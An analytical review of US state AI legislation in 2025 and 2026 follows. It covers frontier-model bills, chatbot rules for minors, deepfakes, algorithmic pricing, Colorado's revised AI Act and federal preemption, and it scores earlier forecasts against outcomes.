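It is less clear what this means for a general-purpose chatbot when someone asks it for help with depression. Gluck and colleagues suggest that developers may need safeguards to keep such models from providing therapy. Safeguards seem a sensible precaution, though whether developers need them will depend on what regulators count as offering therapy.

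FPF's list of new laws also omits laws in Maryland, Nebraska and Texas that limit the use of AI to deny coverage for treatment. MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills, includes them in its review, *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). Nebraska's LB 77, for example, prohibits using an algorithm as the sole basis for denying care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurance isn't one of the subjects that FPF said it excluded, so the omission is hard to explain.

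### Frontier models

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act revived the debate over SB 1047, California's vetoed frontier bill. The table compares SB 53 with the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments. It uses the texts in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), both from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

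| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same, with a computing cost above $100 million; some smaller models derived from these also count |
| Developers with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models |
| Harm in view | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |
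| Safety document | Publish a framework and comply with it | Implement a safety protocol and publish it with redactions |
| Releasing a dangerous model | No direct ban | Banned if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who assess or manage safety risks | No provision |
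| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |

Both bills dropped SB 1047's requirements for outside audits and for the ability to shut a model down completely. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), SB 53 also leaves out SB 1047's proposed state board to oversee frontier models and its requirement that computing providers check whether customers intended to train one.

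Amendments narrowed SB 53 during 2025. Senator Scott Wiener's original version included audits starting in 2030, a revenue threshold of $100 million and penalties of up to $10 million. The amendments removed the audits, raised the threshold to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty to $1 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections.

The committee called the result a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency. That is mostly right, but SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. If a company promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then skips the test to meet a launch date, the state can fine it. The law sets no minimum standard for the tests, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking.

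New York's bill went further than that and would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if they had published an excellent protocol. Gluck and colleagues recognize that frontier bills impose "substantive" duties, unlike most of the disclosure rules they describe, so these bills are a partial exception to the trend the report identifies.

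Their supplement is less reliable on liability. It labels both bills "strict liability," which normally means a party must pay for harm even if it took every precaution. Neither bill does this; both let the attorney general seek penalties for breaking specific duties. An endnote also says the RAISE Act favors third-party audits as part of an affirmative defense, but the version that passed doesn't mention audits.

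### Generative AI and deepfakes

Most of the generative AI bills were meant to help people recognize AI-generated content. Some required a visible label or warning. Others required provenance data, which is attached to a file and records how, when and with what tools someone made it. A newsroom or platform can use this data to trace where a picture came from.

California's AB 853 takes the second approach. It requires large online platforms to let users see whether provenance data is available, and it adds duties for makers of cameras and other recording devices. From 2027, a site that hosts generative AI systems can't knowingly offer a system that leaves out required hidden markers.

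A few bills dealt with other questions. Arkansas's HB 1876, for example, gives ownership of content made with a generative AI tool to the person who provided the input. New York's A 6578, which passed one chamber, would have required developers to publish information about their training data.

FPF's selection rules exclude most laws on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of people. These laws usually make it a crime to create or share deepfakes, or restrict them during elections, and FPF left out both kinds of bill. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counted 67 deepfake laws among the 144 AI laws that states enacted that year, or 47%.

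FPF says health care, chatbots and "innovation safeguards" were the most commonly enacted frameworks. That may be true of rules for companies that build or use AI, but deepfakes were easily the largest subject across all state AI laws. Some deepfake laws also apply to companies. Texas's SB 441, which isn't on FPF's list, requires AI apps and websites to remove sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request.

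### Liability and protections for developers

The liability category includes laws with almost opposite purposes. California's AB 316 removes a defense. If a company's AI agent wrongly deletes a customer's records, for example, the company can't escape liability by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. Utah's HB 452 gives suppliers of mental health chatbots an affirmative defense if they keep certain safety policies. Because the category counts both laws, readers can tell very little from its total about whether states were making AI companies more or less liable.

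Montana's SB 212 creates a "right to compute" that bars the state from restricting the use or development of AI without a compelling government interest. It also requires a risk management policy when AI plays a substantial part in running critical infrastructure, although a plan written to meet federal rules is enough.

HB 149, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, is the broadest of the new laws. It bans AI that encourages self-harm or crime and AI that unlawfully discriminates. But a difference in results alone isn't enough to prove intent to discriminate, so in the earlier hiring example, Texas's attorney general would need more evidence than the gap between men's and women's pass rates.

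The law gives companies several protections:

- They have 60 days to fix a violation.
- A court presumes that they took reasonable care if they followed the relevant provisions.
- They have an affirmative defense if they find and cure a violation and follow a recognized risk management framework.
- They can test products in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised program with some relief from the usual rules.

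The IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, noted in its mid-2025 review that the Texas law still presupposes strong internal controls at companies. The attorney general can demand records of a system's data, testing and safeguards, including records the law doesn't directly require companies to keep. A cautious company will probably keep them anyway. Companies' work has therefore fallen less than the drop in mandatory governance rules suggests, because some of the old duties are now conditions for legal protection.

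### Government use and party politics

Several Republican-led states put limits on their own agencies that they were unwilling to put on businesses. Arkansas's HB 1958, Kentucky's SB 4 and Texas's SB 1964 follow the basic structure of Colorado's Act, which is built around high-risk systems and consequential decisions. Texas's HB 149 and Montana's HB 178 ban certain government uses of AI outright, much as the EU's AI Act does. The Texas bill, for instance, bans government "social scoring," or rating people by their behavior or characteristics.

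These laws are the best evidence that states have not simply retreated from regulating AI. The report covers them only briefly, but a company that sells AI to a state agency may have to meet their standards.

Democrats introduced 75.2% of the bills FPF tracked. Of the 17 industry bills that became law, Republicans sponsored six, or 35%. FPF puts the Republican share of signed bills at nearly 41%, which would make a Republican bill about twice as likely to succeed as a Democratic one, but that figure, as noted earlier, includes government-use laws.

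Gluck and colleagues also say that Republican bills often focused on government use and liability protections. The claim about government use is well supported, since 43.4% of Republican bills were about government, compared with 26.5% of Democratic ones. The shares for liability and accountability were nearly the same, at 15.1% and 13.5%. Republicans may still have written more of the bills that protect companies, but the percentages can't show this because the category also includes bills that expand liability.

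### Do other reviews find the same trend?

Brennen and colleagues, using much broader criteria, counted 159 AI laws in 2025. They similarly found that states moved away from rules on algorithmic discrimination and reviews before deployment, and toward transparency, consumer protection and companion chatbots. They found the same preference for narrow laws in privacy, cryptocurrency and children's online safety, so the causes probably weren't all specific to AI.

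The IAPP, however, which tracks bills that apply across many industries, found more of them in 2025 than the year before. It also found more bills that combined separate rules for several technologies, with Texas's HB 149 as the leading example. The IAPP wrote its review before California's session ended, and its tracker covers proposals as well as laws. Its findings are compatible with FPF's if "moved away" refers to what legislators passed.

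MultiState's list is a tougher test of the claim about transparency. In November 2025, MultiState identified 26 new laws with mandates for private companies that develop or use AI. Only 12 are on FPF's list. Nearly all of the other 14 are narrow, as FPF would predict, but only one, Utah's extension of an earlier law, is mainly about telling consumers that they are dealing with AI. Most of the rest restrict conduct or create liability. Nevada, for example, bars utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service in an emergency, and California bans pricing algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data.

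## Forecasting the next session and checking the forecasts

FPF has published two outlooks that discuss what might happen, though both have "Zero Predictions" in their titles. Lamont wrote the first, *Five Big Questions (and Zero Predictions) for the U.S. State Privacy Landscape*, in late 2024, and Hendrix asked him about it in their January interview. Lamont joked to Hendrix that he always says he will never make a prediction, then makes several, and "no one can hold them against you." Several FPF staff wrote the sequel, *Five Big Questions (and Zero Predictions) for the U.S. Privacy and AI* (2025), and each signed their own answers.

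This caution is defensible, because a single veto can prove a safe-looking forecast wrong. In the same interview, Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, expected many states to follow Colorado's lead, but no other state enacted a law like Colorado's in 2025.

Nobody can score a forecast that only says what may happen. Lamont wrote that Colorado's act "may serve as a template," which would not be clearly false even if no state copied it. A testable version would give an event, a deadline and a probability, such as a 30% chance that a second state enacts a duty of care against algorithmic discrimination by the end of 2025.

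New York University's Center on Technology Policy forecast that companion chatbots would be the most active area of state AI regulation in 2026. Its director reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) that they were. The center is assessing its own forecast, but anyone can check the claim against a list of laws.

The 2025 report by Gluck and colleagues states its expectations a little more firmly than the two articles do. Here are the main expectations from all three, plus one from early 2026. "Right" means only that events went in the direction described.

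| Forecast | Author and date | How firmly | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other states copy the Colorado AI Act | Lamont, late 2024 | "May" | Many tried in 2025; none succeeded |
| Colorado revises its act before it takes effect | Lamont, late 2024 | "Likely" | Right |
| Trump's election leads states to focus on AI discrimination | Lamont, late 2024 | "Could" | Mostly wrong |
| Privacy law becomes an effective way to govern AI | Lamont, late 2024 | "May" | Right in Connecticut and California |
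| Congress overrides state privacy laws | Lamont, late 2024 | Possible, "however faint" | Did not happen |
| Polarization reduces the number of privacy laws | Lamont, late 2024 | "Could" | Fewer new laws; cause unclear |
| California's synthetic-content rules spread | Lamont, January 2025 | "May" | Partly right, but a year late |
| States keep disagreeing over definitions | Gluck and colleagues, October 2025 | "Likely" | Right |
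| AI agents become a subject for legislation | Gluck and colleagues, October 2025 | "Beginning" | Little sign of it in 2026 reviews |
| Activity on algorithmic pricing grows | Gluck and colleagues, October 2025 | "May" | Right |
| States return to health care, chatbots and frontier models | Gluck and colleagues, October 2025 | "Expected" | Right |
| Chatbot laws move from disclosure to restrictions on use | Gluck, December 2025 | A question | Partly, for minors |
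| State versus federal power is the defining issue of 2026 | Rice and Gluck, December 2025 | "Likely" | Too vague to score |
| New laws contain more substantive requirements | FPF, February 2026 | "May" | Mostly right |

### Lamont's expectations for 2025

Lamont's most useful suggestion was probably that legislators could add AI rules to existing privacy laws, which already cover AI systems that process personal data. Minnesota had done so in 2024 by giving people a right to contest significant profiling decisions. In the interview he also said the California privacy agency's draft rules could be one of the biggest technology policy developments of 2025. A company that took his advice would have been watching privacy law when Connecticut amended its statute and California adopted its rules.

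Lamont's weakest suggestion was that changes in federal policy could inspire states to act on AI discrimination themselves. Trump had promised to repeal President Biden's AI order, and the incoming chair of the Federal Trade Commission reportedly planned to end the agency's work on AI bias. Some state legislators did try to act, but the administration's opposition to diversity programs may have discouraged states from acting, as noted earlier.

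Lamont's forecast on synthetic content was early. He had in mind two California laws from 2024, one on disclosing training data and one on marking AI-generated content. New York bills on both subjects passed one chamber in 2025 and went no further. But by mid-2026, Utah, Washington and Connecticut all had laws on provenance data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*.

Lamont's point about polarization concerned commercial privacy laws, which had usually passed with support from both parties. No state passed a new comprehensive privacy law in 2025, which is consistent with his forecast. But Jordan Francis suggested in the Future of Privacy Forum's December article that this could be chance, or that most of the states likely to pass such a law already had. Nine states amended their existing laws. The forecast would have been wrong for AI laws, which rose from just over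 100 in 2024 to 159 in 2025 by the NYU center's count.

### Congress, the president and the states

Lamont told Hendrix that "no one has ever gone broke betting against congressional action" on sweeping privacy legislation. That prediction had held up well by September 2026, when experts still considered a federal privacy law highly unlikely that year (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026, leaving states to continue setting*).

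In 2025, however, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, an approach he hadn't described. It was part of a large budget bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill," and the Senate rejected it after leaders in both parties objected. A later attempt to include similar language in the annual defense bill also failed.

President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 (WashU Law, *All AI Regulations by State*). The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, but it didn't cancel any state law. It also listed subjects that future federal action should leave to the states, including child safety, data centers and state agencies' own use of AI.

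Rice and Gluck identified two problems with the order. Many rules that affect AI are part of privacy, civil rights or consumer laws, so it isn't obvious what counts as an "AI law." And preemption usually replaces state rules with a federal standard, but a simple pause would leave nothing in their place. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the White House released a framework for a federal standard in March 2026.

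According to Brennen, states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states enacting them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, and he thinks federal pressure may have contributed.

Some of that fall is due to the legislative calendar. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only every other year and did not meet in 2026, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) pointed out in January. At least three of them enacted AI laws in 2025, so the calendar probably accounts for three or four of the missing ten.

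The broadband money doesn't explain much either. If the threat had worked, the states with the most to lose should have held back. In July they seemed to have done so, since states without new AI laws had an average of $920.9 million at stake and states with them had $742.2 million. But Brennen calculated that counting California, which joined the states with new laws in September, would reverse the pattern, raising their average to $873.7 million and lowering that of the remaining states to $779.6 million.

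There is better evidence that the order affected which subjects states chose. Legislators were very active on child safety and data centers, two subjects the order had marked as safe, though Brennen notes that both would have attracted attention anyway.

### What happened to the Colorado AI Act

The Colorado AI Act never took effect. In a special session in 2025, legislators moved its start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, after negotiations over a fuller revision failed. Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the act with reservations, set up a working group to rewrite it. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

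Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), or on May 15 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act*. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Lamont correctly forecast amendments but underestimated their extent, since the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals and reenacts the whole part of the code.

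The 2024 act's duty of care is gone, and so are its risk management programs, impact assessments and reports of discrimination to the attorney general. Most of the individual rights remain in a weaker form. Take the earlier example of the employer whose hiring tool ranked 200 applicants:

- Before using the tool, the employer has to say that it uses one and how to find out more. It can leave the details until after a rejection.
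- A rejected applicant can still learn what part the tool played, correct wrong data and ask for human review.
- The employer has to provide that review only as far as is "commercially reasonable." The old test was whether it was technically feasible, so cost is now a better excuse.
- If the employer breaks these rules, it has 60 days to fix the problem before any penalty.

The new law is broader in some respects. It drops the exemption for small employers and covers decisions that delay or alter an opportunity as well as those that deny one. However, it covers hiring but not promotion or dismissal, and it exempts advertising. EPIC complains that many industries likely to use such tools are exempt, and that individuals still can't sue under the law.

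Existing discrimination law still applies, but companies have lost the old presumption of reasonable care. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to suit start-ups that would rather risk a lawsuit than pay for compliance. A large, cautious employer might have preferred the older law, under which it at least knew what it had to do.

### Chatbots

Gluck asked in December 2025 whether legislators would keep relying on disclosure or turn to "outright use restrictions on chatbots, especially for minors." The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Brennen found that states had enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots or similar systems by July 1, six in states under full Democratic control and eight in states under full Republican control.

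Most of these laws build on the ones California and New York passed in 2025, but several have stricter rules for minors. Connecticut's SB 5, which Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026) dates to May 27, requires operators to stop chatbots from having romantic interactions with minors, encouraging them to withdraw from family and friends, or fostering "inappropriate emotional dependence." Washington's law has similar rules.

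Connecticut and Oregon also make it harder for operators to avoid knowing a user's age. Their protections apply when an operator "knows or has reason to believe" that the user is under 18, whereas California's 2025 law required actual knowledge.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) describes the Connecticut law as a "potential ban" on providing chatbots to children. It may prove to be a ban for some products, because an operator can't lawfully offer a chatbot to a minor unless it can reliably prevent the listed behavior. The law works as a set of design rules for operators that can prevent that behavior.

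California went further beyond disclosure requirements in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 1119. The law requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets an injured child or a parent sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A year earlier, legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 243.

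States have mostly regulated how chatbots behave toward minors, without banning minors from using them. Republican-backed bills include strong age verification and parental oversight more often than Democratic-backed ones.

### Frontier models, audits and AI at work

Gluck and colleagues expected states to return to regulating frontier models, an easy prediction because Illinois, Michigan and Rhode Island were already considering bills. They also thought legislators might have dropped outside audits in 2025 to avoid overly complex requirements.

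Illinois brought audits back with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to arrange yearly third-party audits. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

New York, by contrast, moved closer to California's SB 53. *New York RAISE Act*, by the news outlet The Paypers (2026), reports that the final RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and has a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have allowed a $10 million fine. The revenue threshold and maximum fine now match SB 53, although New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Developers can now prepare for the two laws together more easily.

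Connecticut took only one part of this model. SB 5 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers but doesn't require safety frameworks or incident reports. Its rules on AI in employment require notices to workers and applicants but not bias audits. Employers still have some reason to test their tools, because a court can consider evidence of anti-bias testing in a discrimination case.

California's other September signings are harder to fit into a trend toward transparency. SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. It is much like SB 7, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier as too broad, and he signed it even though the California Chamber of Commerce made a similar objection. WilmerHale also reports that AB 1405 and SB 813 set up a state framework for auditing AI, including independent organizations to verify systems. SB 813 had been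 on FPF's list of unfinished bills in 2025.

Projecting the 2025 trend forward would have meant expecting more notices and fewer duties, which is what happened in Colorado but not in Illinois or California. The Future of Privacy Forum forecast more accurately in its February 2026 list of enacted laws, which predicted more rules for particular sectors, more attention to minors and "a growing emphasis on substantive requirements." It had an advantage because 38 legislatures were already in session by the end of January.

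### Pricing, health care and AI agents

The forecast on algorithmic pricing was the most specific in the 2025 report, and it held up well. Gluck and colleagues wrote that activity might grow, with more precise definitions and stronger disclosure rules or prohibitions. FPF tracked over 100 state and federal bills in 2026, according to its *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026). New York's 2025 law had only required a notice when a company used personal data to set a price, but Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey banned some of these practices in 2026.

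But the three states didn't agree on a definition. Suppose a supermarket's app offers one lapsed customer 20% off her groceries based on her past purchases. Maryland allows this because its ban covers only higher prices. Connecticut allows it if the store prominently posts the discount and its terms. New Jersey probably prohibits it unless the offer is part of a loyalty program or a public discount open to a broad group. New Jersey is also the only one of the three where the customer could sue.

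A separate group of laws restricts pricing tools that use competitors' data. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* explains that these laws address antitrust concerns, while laws on personal data address unfairness and deception. Counts of "algorithmic pricing laws" can therefore differ a lot depending on whether they include both groups.

Legislators also returned to health care, as expected. Brennen counted at least six new laws restricting health insurers' use of AI, in both Republican-led states such as Iowa and Democratic-led states such as Washington.

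AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks on their own, are the least certain case. Gluck and colleagues cited two early examples from 2025, a Virginia pilot that used agents to help cut regulations and Delaware's plan for a testing program. They argued that ordinary risk assessments may not work well for agents, because an agent makes many decisions in sequence and it is hard to trace which one caused harm. Brennen's July review doesn't list agents among the year's main subjects, but this is hardly evidence that the forecast was wrong, since Gluck and colleagues never said when laws on agents would arrive.

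### A patchwork or a consensus?

Gluck and colleagues correctly predicted that states would keep disagreeing over definitions, though few people would have expected otherwise. Colorado's 2024 act, for example, applied the phrase "substantial factor" to a tool capable of altering a decision, while Connecticut's SB 5 applies it only to a tool that "meaningfully alters" the outcome. A company that assumed the phrase meant the same thing in both laws could easily misjudge whether its hiring software was covered.

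Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, presents the case of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the technology trade group where Lamont once worked. The association argues that differences in state laws' definitions, duties and enforcement raise costs and create legal uncertainty, and it wants a consistent national approach. Its members would bear those costs, and they would also benefit if a national law were weaker than the state ones.

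Hayden, writing for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, treats state policies as evidence of what Americans want. The chatbot laws give this view some support, since Republican-led and Democratic-led states both passed them, with many of the same protections. But the share of AI laws with sponsors from both parties barely changed, from 32% in 2025 to 31% in 2026. Brennen describes this as lawmakers in both parties working on similar subjects, mostly in separate bills.

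Both readings are partly right, because states agree on many of the problems but differ on the rules. The differences burden a company less if it can satisfy every state by following the strictest rule. It often can with chatbot notices. Connecticut, Washington and Georgia require a reminder every hour for minors and every three hours for adults, so an operator could show everyone the hourly reminder. With pricing, the supermarket would have to give up a discount that Maryland allows or run different systems in different states.
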